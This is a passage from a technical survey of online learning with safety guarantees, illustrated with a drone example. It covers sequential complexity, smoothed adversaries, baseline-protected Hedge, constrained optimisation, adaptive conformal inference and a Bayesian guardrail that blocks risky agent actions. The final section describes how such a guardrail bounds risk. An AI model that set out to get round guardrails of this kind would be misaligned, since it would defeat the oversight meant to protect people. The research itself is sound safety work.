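For infinite classes, i.i.d. bounds often use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. A class that can fit noise can also fit chance patterns in its training data. In the definition, each of T fixed points xₜ gets a sign εₜ of +1 or −1 from a coin toss. The complexity is the expected value of the largest average of εₜf(xₜ) that any function f in the class achieves.

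Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, let each point depend on the earlier tosses. Sequential Rademacher complexity is

Rₜₒₜ = max over trees x of the expected value of max over f of (1/T) Σ εₜ f( xₜ(ε₁, …, εₜ₋₁) ).

A threshold rule outputs 1 for taking off and 0 for staying down. On 10,000 fixed readings, the expected maximum is about 0.008, and it shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of readings. On the binary-search tree, some threshold outputs 1 exactly where the toss was +1, so the expected maximum is 0.5 however long the run is.

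Rakhlin and colleagues proved that, when the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, the best achievable average regret lies between Rₜₒₜ and 2Rₜₒₜ. A class is therefore learnable online exactly when Rₜₒₜ goes to zero. They also proved that online learnability is equivalent to a law of large numbers for martingales, under which each function's average observed cost approaches its average conditional mean, uniformly across the class. An argument that combines regret with concentration covers every policy in an infinite class only if this uniform convergence holds.

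Replacing the sharp threshold with a ramp, which lowers the output gradually from 1 to 0, makes the class learnable, mainly because it weakens the comparator. A ramp gives nearly equal outputs to nearly equal readings, so when the binary search closes in on one point, every ramp does badly there too.

Rakhlin and colleagues also show that neural networks with bounded weights are learnable online, but they don't give an algorithm that learns them. Their bound on the networks' complexity is far too loose for practical use. For three layers, a thousand inputs and every limit set to 1, the bound exceeds ten billion after 10,000 rounds, although the complexity can't be greater than 1.

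### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

By round 30 of the binary search, the adversary has to place its reading in an interval less than two billionths wide. Gusts and measurement errors would normally prevent such precision.

In each round, a σ-smooth adversary chooses a distribution under which no event is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. If σ is 1, the data are i.i.d. from the base. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. With σ = 0.01 and a uniform base, the adversary can concentrate on as little as 1% of the range. After about seven halvings, the interval it needs to hit is smaller than that, so it starts to miss. It can still label the readings however it likes and react to everything the learner has done.

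The remedy is to replace the infinite class with a finite cover, a list of rules that includes a close proxy for every rule in the class. For thresholds, the learner divides the range into T/σ equal cells and runs Hedge on one threshold per cell. Any other threshold disagrees with its proxy only on readings in a single cell. The adversary can hit a given cell with probability at most 1/T per round, or about once in the whole run. Even the fullest cell should receive no more than about 13 readings in the cases below. The second column of the table adds this number to Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds. The third column shows how often a frozen policy might fail if its risk under the base distribution is 0.5%.

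| σ | Learner's regret, at most | Frozen policy's expected failures, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 248 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 272 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 315 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 352 | 10,000 |

The frozen policy's limit is inversely proportional to σ because the adversary can concentrate probability on the courses where the policy fails. The learner's limit hardly changes with σ, but it limits only regret.

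Haghtalab and colleagues extend this to any class of finite VC dimension d. Such a class has a cover of at most (41/ε)^d rules that is accurate to within ε, and the resulting regret is of order √(Td ln(T/dσ)), apart from smaller terms. Raising d from 1 to 100 multiplies the leading term by roughly ten, far more than any change of σ in the table does. They also prove that regret must depend on ln(1/σ), because an adversary can cut the range into 1/σ intervals, treat each as a single point, and still run about log₂(1/σ) steps of binary search.

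The general proof is difficult when the adversary is adaptive. Any of infinitely many rules may turn out best in hindsight, so the proof must show that none of them disagrees with its proxy too often, and the usual argument for this needs independent data. Haghtalab and colleagues restore independence with a coupling. Suppose the adversary draws uniformly from a set S that covers a fraction σ of the range. If we instead draw k points uniformly from the whole range and pick one at random from those that fall in S, the pick has exactly the adversary's distribution, unless all k points miss S, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.01, 9,210 draws per round make a miss in 10,000 rounds practically impossible. The adversary's readings then belong to a larger set of independent readings. Extra readings can only add disagreements, so a limit on disagreements in the larger set also covers the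 adversary's readings.

Hedge on a cover is usually impossible to run. With d = 10 and ε at one in a million, the upper bound on the cover's size is about 10⁷⁶ rules. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that only need a routine for finding the best rule on a given data set, much like ordinary training. The regret of one of them grows as 1/√σ instead of with the logarithm of 1/σ, and at σ = 0.000001 the factor 1/√σ is 1,000. The paper also proves that any algorithm that commits to a rule before seeing the input, and accesses the class only through such a routine, needs time of at least order 1/√σ.

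### Other limits on the adversary

The learner has to know the base distribution to build a cover. This is a strong requirement for a drone in unfamiliar places. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gave the first algorithm that achieves sublinear regret without this knowledge when the labels are arbitrary. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) does this with a training routine like the one above, but its rate is a factor of √d worse than the best possible.

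*Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) limits the adversary in another way, by allowing at most K different distributions during the run. The distributions can be anything, and the learner need not know them in advance. When K is small compared with T, the regret is of order √(KTd log T). This bound is useful for a drone that meets a few kinds of weather, but not if every flight brings a new distribution. Limiting the number of distributions is closely related to smoothness, because each of the K distributions is at most K times as concentrated as their average.

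Blanchard and Kpotufe ask when a learner can achieve sublinear regret if the adversary must take each distribution from some set U. The answer depends on both U and the class of rules. For adaptive adversaries, it is based on how many more errors the adversary can force. They call a reading critical at depth k if, whichever label it gets, the adversary can continue the game for k − 1 more steps. To continue, the adversary needs a distribution in U that gives the next set of critical readings a probability of at least ε. Learning is possible exactly when, for every ε, there is a limit to the depth the adversary can reach. If U includes all distributions, this limit is the Littlestone dimension.

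For an oblivious adversary and a class of finite VC dimension, the condition uses a tree of distributions instead. Wherever the tree splits, the two branches have rules that disagree with probability at least ε, and all later rules along a branch nearly agree with that branch's rule. Learning is possible exactly when, for every ε, such trees have limited depth. For some classes this condition is weaker than the adaptive one, so a problem that is learnable against an oblivious adversary can become unlearnable when the adversary reacts to the learner.

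For thresholds, the two conditions are equivalent. There must be a base distribution such that any interval with a small probability under it also has a small probability under every distribution in U. Only intervals matter, because two thresholds always disagree on an interval. For linear classifiers, which divide a space with a flat boundary, the same condition applies to the strips between parallel boundaries. In both cases, a single algorithm works for every U that permits learning, and it does not need U as an input. When some threshold is always right, this algorithm is the cautious learner from the start of the section.

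### COMPASS-Hedge

A learner designed for an adversary may have more regret than necessary if the data turn out to be i.i.d. With i.i.d. data, if one of the N policies beats every other by an average of at least Δ per round, the best possible regret is of order (ln N)/Δ, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T. "Best of both worlds" algorithms adapt to either case without knowing which one they face. Such an algorithm can still have regret of order √T against an old policy that its makers trusted.

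Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, add protection for that policy. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, needs full information and a baseline policy named in advance. It has three guarantees:

- Against the baseline, its regret is of order log² T in any environment.
- Against the best of N policies, its regret is of order √(T ln N) log² T, provided the adversary reacts only mildly to the past.
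- With i.i.d. losses and a gap of Δ, its regret is of order (ln N)(log² T)/Δ.

The algorithm mixes Hedge with the baseline. Suppose its current budget for Hedge's regret is 100. It then gives Hedge about 1% of the probability and the baseline 99%. If Hedge falls more than 100 failures behind the best policy, the algorithm at least doubles the budget and starts again, so the mixture can lose only about one failure to the baseline before a restart. The algorithm raises Hedge's share only once the baseline is over 200 failures behind the best policy. By then Hedge is at least 100 failures ahead of the baseline, and the mixture is about one ahead. Doubling Hedge's share to 2% risks two failures, and the earlier gain offsets one of them. Each later doubling works the same way, so earlier gains offset nearly all of the new risk. Small losses remain at each step, and the number of steps produces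 the log² T.

The grounded drone makes a good baseline. At the earlier loss of 0.1 per round on the ground, Hedge's limit on total loss over 10,000 rounds was 1,152. COMPASS-Hedge lowers the limit to about 1,085, if we ignore the constants hidden in the theorem. The advantage grows with time. Over a million rounds, COMPASS-Hedge's limit is about 190 above the baseline's loss, compared with 1,517 for Hedge. The makers could also use a certified frozen policy as the baseline. On courses from the tested distribution, the certified bound would then hold for the learner too, with a small amount added. On other courses, the learner would only be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the frozen policy, which may do badly there.

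The other two guarantees are much weaker at realistic lengths. Again ignoring constants, the adversarial bound for 100 policies and 10,000 rounds is about 18,000 failures, which is more than the number of flights. With a gap of 0.1, the i.i.d. bound drops below ordinary Hedge's worst-case bound only after about 100 million rounds. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra logarithms to the search for the right budget and leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid them. The condition on the adversary also excludes the neighbour who hangs nets after one flight, because in that case a single choice changes the losses in every later round.

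The guarantee against the baseline requires full information. With bandit feedback, the drone must try other policies, and each trial may cause a failure that the baseline would have avoided. An earlier result shows that, under bandit feedback, constant regret against a fixed baseline policy implies linear regret against some other policy.

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. It stayed close to a market index fund, and its regret against Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight, was much lower than that of two versions of Hedge. The test covers only one market history, so it is weak evidence about safety in other settings.

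### Is the worst case realistic?

Haghtalab and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis can be badly misleading. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, runs quickly in practice but takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems. These problems were so hard to construct that researchers published papers on how to do it. Anyone who judged the simplex method by its worst case would reject a very useful algorithm.

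Research on distribution shift has a similar dispute. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, consider systems that train on several environments and then face a new one. They object that researchers often test on a single, unreasonably difficult environment. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no specialised method beat ordinary training when results were averaged over several choices of test environment. In their view, people use worst-case analysis because they want a system to work even in the worst case, not because they expect anyone to choose the environments maliciously. They accept that such analysis can be appropriate for safety-critical applications.

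Their alternative keeps the adversary but measures regret over many rounds. In each round, the adversary presents a mixture of known environments and the learner updates its predictor. For strongly convex losses, ordinary training on everything seen so far achieves the best possible worst-case regret. A designer who wants to beat ordinary training must therefore assume more about how the environments change.

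The critics have the better case for accidental shifts. Weather isn't chosen to exploit the drone's weak points, and a smooth adversary with a moderate σ already allows for much worse luck than a season is likely to bring. But the difficulty of finding a hard case protects the drone from an attacker only until someone finds one. An attacker with a copy of the frozen policy and a simulator could take their time looking for failures and then use the same course repeatedly.

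The makers can't estimate σ from past flights, since an attacker may behave normally until an attack is worthwhile. This is a serious problem for a frozen policy, because overestimating σ a hundredfold makes the limit on its failures up to a hundred times too low. For the threshold learner, lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the regret limit only from 272 to 315, so its makers can assume a much more precise attacker than they expect.

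## Keeping the number of safety violations low over a whole run

The regret bounds so far combine safety and usefulness in a single loss. When the makers gave the grounded drone a loss of 0.1 per round, they made ten rounds on the ground count as much as one crash. A learner that minimises total loss will accept a crash if it avoids more than ten idle rounds. The alternative is to limit the danger and ask for the best performance within that limit.

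Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, apply this idea to credit card fraud. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in their data are fraudulent, so a program that approves everything is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud. Their program instead minimises mistakes on legitimate transactions, under a separate constraint that it assign every fraudulent transaction a probability of fraud close to 1.

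### Costs and constraints from an adversary

Constrained online convex optimisation adds one element to the ordinary game. Along with the cost function fₜ, the adversary reveals a convex constraint function gₜ after the learner has picked xₜ. A choice x is safe in that round if gₜ(x) ≤ 0. Regret is defined as before, except that the comparator must be safe. The other measure is the cumulative constraint violation,

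violation = Σ max( gₜ(xₜ), 0 ).

Only the excess counts, so a very cautious round doesn't make up for a dangerous one.

Suppose the learner again sets the drone's cruising speed between 0 and 1. The loss is now the delay, 1 minus the speed, and the constraint function is the speed minus that day's safe limit, which the learner discovers only after the flight. The diameter D and the gradient limit G are both still 1. A total violation of 100 could mean the drone was 0.01 too fast on all 10,000 flights, or 0.5 too fast on 200 of them.

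### A limit that holds only on average

Whether a learner can match the best safe comparator depends on which comparators count as safe. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, allow any comparator that meets the limit on average over the run, and prove that no learner can always match the best of them. Their counterexample is a game in which each side has two options. If the learner were flying a drone, it would choose to fly fast or slowly, the adversary would choose the weather, and the average strain on the airframe would have to stay within a limit.

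| | Calm day | Gusty day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | earns 1, strain 1 below the limit | earns 1, strain 1 above the limit |
| Slow | earns 0, strain 1 below the limit | loses 1, strain 1 below the limit |

The adversary sends gusty days as long as the learner has flown fast on more than three quarters of the days so far. If the learner never slows down enough, its average strain stays at least half a unit above the limit. Once its share of fast days falls to three quarters, the adversary sends calm days until half of all days have been calm, and then starts again.

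At that point a drone that always flew fast would have earned 1 per day, with an average strain exactly at the limit. The learner has flown slowly on at least one day in eight, so it has earned at most 7/8 per day. Its regret is at least 1,250 after 10,000 days and never becomes sublinear.

The comparator exceeds the limit for most of the run, and calm days at the end bring it back under. The learner can't rely on this, because the adversary sends calm days only after the learner has slowed down. Knowing the length of the run doesn't help either. Suppose the first 5,000 of 10,000 days are gusty, and the rest are either all calm or decided by coin tosses. A learner that slows down early loses too much if the remaining days are all calm, and one that doesn't must fly slowly for most of the second half if they are decided by coin tosses. Any learner that meets the limit in both cases has an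 expected regret of roughly 1,100 or more in one of them.

Mannor and colleagues also work out what a learner can achieve, which in this game is an average of 1 − q per day, where q is the share of gusty days. No learner can guarantee more for every q. If half the days are gusty, the learner can earn 5,000 over 10,000 days, compared with 10,000 for the drone that always flew fast.

Lekeufack and Jordan (2024), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, contrast this with the problem most later researchers study, in which the comparator must be safe in every round. In the example, the comparator may then fly fast with probability at most one half, because any higher probability exceeds the limit on a gusty day, so it earns only 2,500. Sublinear regret is now possible, largely because the comparator earns so much less.

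*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced an intermediate comparator, which must stay within its budget over short windows. For a version of the problem with constraints but no costs, Sinha and Vaze prove a violation bound of order √(ST) if some fixed choice meets the limits over every window of S rounds. Here, unlike above, cautious rounds may offset dangerous ones. Ignoring constants, the bound over 10,000 flights is about 1,390 if the window is a week, or 192 flights. If the window is the entire run, the bound is 10,000, which guarantees nothing.

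### A penalty that grows with past violations

If a single choice is safe in every round, a learner with no other goal can easily keep the violation low by running gradient descent with the violation as its loss. As with the grounded drone, that choice has a total violation of zero, so the regret bound of GD√T also limits the learner's total violation. In the speed example, the limit is 100 over 10,000 rounds. But this loss doesn't penalise the drone for flying more slowly than it needs to.

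To limit the cost as well, Sinha and Vaze run gradient descent on a weighted sum of cost and violation, and raise the weight on violation as past violations add up. Divide all costs and violations by 2GD, and let Qₜ be the total violation up to round t on this scale. In round t the learner descends on

fₜ(x) + Φ′(Qₜ) max( gₜ(x), 0 ), where Φ(Q) = exp( Q / 2√T ) − 1.

The derivative Φ′ is the weight. Because Φ is convex, it rises in each round by at most Φ′(Qₜ) times that round's violation, which is exactly the penalty the learner pays. The comparator never pays a penalty. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

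Φ(Q_T) + regret ≤ regret on the weighted sum.

The gradients of the weighted sum are larger than those of the cost by a factor of at most 1 + Φ′(Q_T), so gradient descent with adaptive steps keeps the right-hand side below √T (1 + Φ′(Q_T)). Substituting the formula for Φ and rearranging leaves

½ exp( Q_T / 2√T ) + regret ≤ √T + 1.

Both guarantees follow from this line. The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most √T + 1. The regret can't be below −T/2, because on this scale two choices differ in cost by at most ½ per round, and this limits how large the exponential can be. On the original scale, the theorem states

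regret ≤ 2GD(√T + 1) and violation ≤ 4GD√T ln( 2(1 + 2T) ).

For 10,000 flights with GD = 1, the regret is at most 202 and the violation at most 4,239. This violation bound averages 0.42 per flight, where the greatest possible excess is 1, and falls to 0.01 per flight only after about 60 million flights. If the learner instead chose probabilities for the 100 policies, GD would be about 14 and the violation bound about 60,000, which is six times the number of flights.

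Much of this comes from the algorithm, not from a loose proof. With T = 10,000, the weight on violation starts at 0.005 and reaches 1 only when the total violation is about 2,119. Suppose the safe speed limit is 0.5 every day. While the weight is below 1, flying faster reduces the delay more than it increases the penalty, so the drone raises its speed to 1 and stays there for over 4,000 flights.

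### Remembering every constraint

In *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, Vaze and Sinha (2025) make the learner satisfy every constraint it has already seen. After each round it takes a gradient step on the cost alone, then moves to the nearest point that was safe in all rounds so far. The comparator is always one of these points, so the regret proof for ordinary gradient descent still works.

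In the speed example, the drone never exceeds the lowest limit it has encountered. It violates the constraint only when a new limit is lower still, and by no more than the drop. These drops add up to at most 1, however long the run is.

With two or more settings, the remaining safe region can shrink in more complicated ways. Many researchers believed that any algorithm with regret of order √T must, in the worst case, have a violation of at least that order. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) disproved this for two settings in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*. Each time the learner is outside the new safe region, the region has lost a piece. Losing a narrow piece shortens the perimeter considerably, and losing a broad one reduces the area. The perimeter and area are finite at the start and never increase, which limits the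 violation to 4GD T^(1/3).

The table compares the guarantees for 10,000 rounds with GD = 1.

| Method | Regret, at most | Total violation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on violation alone | no useful limit | 100 |
| Growing penalty | 202 | 4,239 |
| Remembering constraints, one setting | 150 | 1 |
| Remembering constraints, two settings | 150 | 86 |

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the violation with two settings doesn't grow with T, but later refuted this in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026). Their adversary uses the costs to steer the learner to a point at the edge of the safe region, makes that point unsafe, and repeats. With d settings, this forces a violation of order T^((d−1)/2d), which is T^(1/4) for two settings and approaches √T as d grows. They also report a 2026 proof by Sarkar and Sinha that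 the violation never exceeds order √T for any number of settings. A different algorithm might still do better, because the only known lower bound of order √T for all algorithms applies only when there are at least as many settings as rounds.

A learner can also accept more regret in exchange for less violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives bounds of order T^β on regret and T^(1−β) on violation for smooth functions, where the learner's makers choose β between ½ and 1. With β = ¾ and T = 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 1,000 and the violation bound is 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lekeufack and Jordan let the learner use forecasts of the next cost and constraint. Their bounds replace T with the total squared error of the forecasts, so a drone can do much better with good weather forecasts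 and, apart from constants, does no worse than before with bad ones.

Because the drone remembers every constraint, an adversary can also stop it permanently by creating one day on which no speed above zero is safe. The drone's regret stays low because the only comparator that is safe in every round also stands still.

### What zero violation requires

A total violation of 1 may still come from one flight at full speed on a day when any movement was dangerous. If the adversary can set any limit after seeing the drone's speed, only a drone that stands still is certain to avoid a violation. All guarantees of zero violation therefore restrict which constraints are allowed.

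Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) assume in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* that the constraints change only slightly from one round to the next. They prove sublinear regret with no violation in any round, which they describe as the first such guarantee for changing constraints. Slow change helps because a small margin is then enough to stay safe. In the speed example, if the limit never falls by more than 0.001 per day, a drone that starts safely and then flies 0.001 below the previous day's limit is always safe. Over 10,000 flights, this margin adds 10 units of delay.

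*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) lets conditions change arbitrarily between rounds but assumes that one fixed, unknown rule determines which actions are safe in which conditions. The learner gets noisy measurements of how close each action came to the safety limit. It must also know in advance a set of possible rules that includes the true one, and some actions that are safe under all of them. Without known safe actions, the learner could violate the constraint on its first move.

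Suppose the drone carries a load of unknown weight w, somewhere between 1 and 4, and a speed x is safe if wx ≤ 1. Speeds up to 0.25 are safe for every possible weight, so the drone starts there and measures the strain. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It discards the weights that don't fit the measurements, which might leave those between 1.5 and 2.5.
2. It finds the speeds that are safe for at least one remaining weight, here up to 0.67. An ordinary low-regret algorithm chooses a speed from this optimistic set, which contains the best safe speed.
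3. It finds the speeds that are safe for every remaining weight, here up to 0.4, and scales the chosen speed back into this pessimistic set.
4. The drone flies at the reduced speed and measures the strain again.

Flying at 0.4 also gives a clearer measurement than flying at 0.25, because the strain is larger compared with the noise. This narrows the range of possible weights, so the drone can fly faster. For linear constraints like this one, Sridharan and Yoo prove regret of order √T, while the best earlier result was T^(2/3). With high probability, no action in the whole run is unsafe.

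Safe actions don't always give the learner the information it needs. Suppose a drone has to find out whether a tunnel is wide enough, and the only action it knows to be safe is hovering outside. Without a suitable sensor, it could hover for 10,000 rounds and learn nothing. Sridharan and Yoo define a quantity that compares what the learner loses by keeping to the pessimistic set with what it learns there. They prove that if this quantity stays large on average, any safe algorithm has linear regret.

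Realisability is the assumption that the true rule is on the learner's list. If the load actually weighs 5, the opening speed of 0.25 is already unsafe.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Some methods limit how often errors occur without a model of the constraint or any restriction on the adversary. Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a range. If a program forecasts the strongest gust of the day, the makers can use its past errors to make the range wide enough to have covered the actual gust on 99% of past days. When the days are i.i.d., the range covers a new day's gust with about 99% probability. If the drone flies only when it can handle every gust in the range, it is in danger only when the gust falls outside the range.

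Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption about the days. They adjust the level αₜ, the share of past errors that the range may leave out. A lower level means a wider range and a more cautious drone. Below zero, the range contains every possible gust and the drone stays on the ground. After each round,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ( α − errₜ ),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the gust fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0099 and a round without one raises it by 0.0001. One error therefore cancels 99 rounds without errors.

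To bound the number of errors, add up all the changes to the level:

number of errors = αT + ( α₁ − α_{T+1} ) / γ.

The level can never fall below −γ. Once it is negative, the range covers everything, so no error can occur and the level rises. With a starting level of 1% and 10,000 rounds, the drone makes at most 100 + (0.01 + 0.01)/0.01 = 102 errors, a rate of 1.02%. Gibbs and Candès state a single bound that also covers rates below the target,

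|error rate − α| ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / γT,

which gives at most 2%. Both figures hold for every sequence of gusts, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the range. The forecasts can be as poor as they like, although the drone will then spend more time on the ground.

The errors may still come all at once. After 5,000 rounds without an error, the level has risen to 0.51, and the range leaves out about half of the past errors. An adversary can then cause 52 errors in a row before the level drops below zero. Makers who only need to avoid too many errors, not too few, can prevent this by capping the level at its starting value of 1%. The calculation above still gives an upper limit, which now applies to every stretch of the run, so a week of 192 flights can contain at most three errors.

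In tests on stock market volatility with a target error rate of 10%, the method's error rate over two-year periods stayed about as close to the target as it would have if errors had occurred independently with a 10% chance each time. A version with a fixed level strayed far from the target on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Coverage without good judgement

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A drone could meet a 1% target by staying on the ground for 99 of every 100 rounds and flying in any weather on the other, even if every flight ended in disaster. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make their method swing between too much caution and too little.

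In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) examine whether low regret rules out such behaviour. Regret here is measured with the pinball loss. For a target of 1%, this loss is 0.99 for each unit by which the gust exceeds the top of the range, and 0.01 for each unit by which the top of the range exceeds the gust. The method of Gibbs and Candès amounts to gradient descent on this loss, but its error bound does not follow from gradient descent's regret bound. Ramalingam and colleagues find that low regret implies the right error rate if the outcomes are i.i.d. and the learner ignores any information about the day ahead, but not if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

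Sublinear regret does not guarantee the target error rate, because regret depends on how far outcomes exceed the threshold, while the error rate depends on how often they do. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which the correct threshold is the same in every round and the learner's threshold in round t is too high by 1/√t. The learner's regret is sublinear, but it never makes an error, so its error rate is below the target. Reversing the sign makes the example dangerous, because the learner's threshold is then always too low and it makes an error in every one of 10,000 rounds, with a total regret of only about 197.

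Having the right error rate does not guarantee low regret either. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies learners whose average gradient goes to zero, a property that includes having the right error rate. A learner that alternates between fixed points on either side of the best choice can have this property even though its average regret never shrinks.

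A stronger requirement, low swap regret, does rule out the drone that alternates between staying on the ground and flying recklessly. Swap regret groups the rounds by the threshold the learner used and measures regret separately within each group. This drone has high swap regret because a more cautious threshold would have done much better in the rounds when it flies in any weather. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to having the target error rate at every threshold the learner uses.

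*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* shows that ordinary regret is also enough if the learner replaces each pinball loss with its tangent line at the chosen threshold. When errors are too frequent, these lines slope downwards on average, so a comparator with a very high threshold would do far better than the learner. A bound on regret against all such comparators therefore limits the excess errors. *A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* (2026) extends this to several target rates at once, with lower regret giving tighter control of each. These results control the overall error rate, but they don't rule out the alternating drone.

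### A safe option in every round

All the positive results depend on a safe option, but they differ in whether the learner has to know what it is. Sinha and Vaze require some choice to be safe in every round, but the learner may have to discover it by violating constraints. Sridharan and Yoo give the learner a few safe actions at the start, which lets it avoid violations altogether. In adaptive conformal inference, the safe option is the range that contains every possible value, and the error bound holds only if the learner can use it as soon as the level drops below zero. In settings where a single mistake can do unlimited harm, the safe option is to abstain.

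If no choice is safe throughout, the guarantees weaken quickly. For the version without costs, Sinha and Vaze prove a bound on total violation of order P^(1/3) T^(2/3), where P is the smallest total violation any fixed choice could have achieved over its worst stretch of rounds. When P is 100 and T is 10,000, the bound is about 2,150, ignoring constants.

A range that contains every gust protects a drone on the ground, because the drone can stay there. In the air, the drone must still act, and the range doesn't rule out any gust. To apply the 102-error limit to decisions in flight, the makers need a manoeuvre, such as an immediate landing, that is safe at every moment and in any wind the adversary can produce.

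## Bounding the risk of the next action with a Bayesian posterior

Refusing a dangerous flight before take-off requires an upper limit on the risk of that particular flight, which a limit of 102 errors in 10,000 flights doesn't provide. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive such limits for use in a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that are too risky. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, but the highest risk that any member predicts is never below the true risk.

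### Theories and their weights

The system starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories. Each theory assigns a probability to everything the system might observe, and to the event that a proposed action causes harm. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, such as a crash. Each theory also has a prior weight, and these weights add up to one. After every observation, the system uses Bayes' rule to multiply each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so they again add up to one. The new weights are the posterior.

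Suppose the drone can fly through a valley or take a detour over open ground, and its makers consider three theories. Under the calm theory, every flight has a 1% chance of crashing, and under the rough theory, 10%. Under the nets theory, the chance is also 1% for the first 50 flights, but then the neighbour hangs nets across the valley and 90% of flights through it crash. The drone has now flown through the valley 50 times without crashing.

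| Theory | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Crash risk in the valley | Crash risk on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 85.4% | 1% | 1% |
| Nets | 10% | 14.2% | 90% | 1% |
| Rough | 30% | 0.4% | 10% | 10% |

The average risk over the posterior is 13.7% in the valley and 1.0% on the detour. These are sensible estimates, but they aren't upper limits, because if the rough theory is true, the risk on the detour is ten times its average.

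### Independent data

If the observations are i.i.d. and the true theory is on the list, its posterior weight goes to 100% with probability one. Each observation changes the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's weight and another theory's, and the average change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories, which is positive. If the calm theory is true, the log ratio of its weight to the rough theory's grows by an average of about 0.071 per flight, so after 100 flights the ratio has typically grown by a factor of 1,250.

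Bengio and colleagues then pick a cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. From then on, the cautious theory's prediction is an upper limit on the true risk.

We can't tell from the theorem when this begins, or from the data whether it has begun. It would take about 150,000 flights to distinguish a crash rate of 1% from one of 1.1% as clearly as above. A run of safe flights early on can also make the rule underestimate the risk. Suppose the rough theory is true, and we leave out the nets theory because the i.i.d. assumption excludes it. After 50 safe flights, the calm theory has the highest product, so the rule puts the risk of the detour at 1% when it is 10%.

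### Data that depend on the past

Without the i.i.d. assumption, each observation may depend, under a given theory, on everything before it, and the true theory's weight need not approach 100%. The calm and nets theories make the same predictions for the first 50 flights, so those flights can't change the six-to-one ratio between their weights. Instead of convergence, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall very far.

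To see why, take 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. When an outcome occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies this number by

(average probability that the theories gave the outcome) / (probability that the true theory gave it),

where the average uses the current weights. Now take the expected value of this factor. Each outcome occurs with its true probability, which cancels the denominator, so what remains is the sum of the average probabilities over the possible outcomes. That sum is at most 1. The number therefore never grows on average, and by Ville's inequality it has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

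true theory's posterior weight ≥ δ × its prior weight, at all times.

In the table, the rough theory's weight has fallen by a factor of 82. If that theory is true, the inequality bounds the probability of such a fall at 1.2%, and the actual probability of 50 safe flights in a row is 0.5%. The inequality can't be improved in general. For example, suppose a false theory assigns the first outcome a probability of 1, the true theory assigns it δ, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that outcome occurs, the true theory's weight drops to about δ times its prior weight (when that prior is small) and stays there.

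The next step is to form the set of plausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. This rule comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that

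true risk of an action ≤ highest risk that any theory in the set predicts.

A single δ covers every action at every time, so the bound holds no matter who proposes the actions or how they choose them. It also holds when an adversary influences the data, provided that some theory on the list correctly describes the adversary's behaviour.

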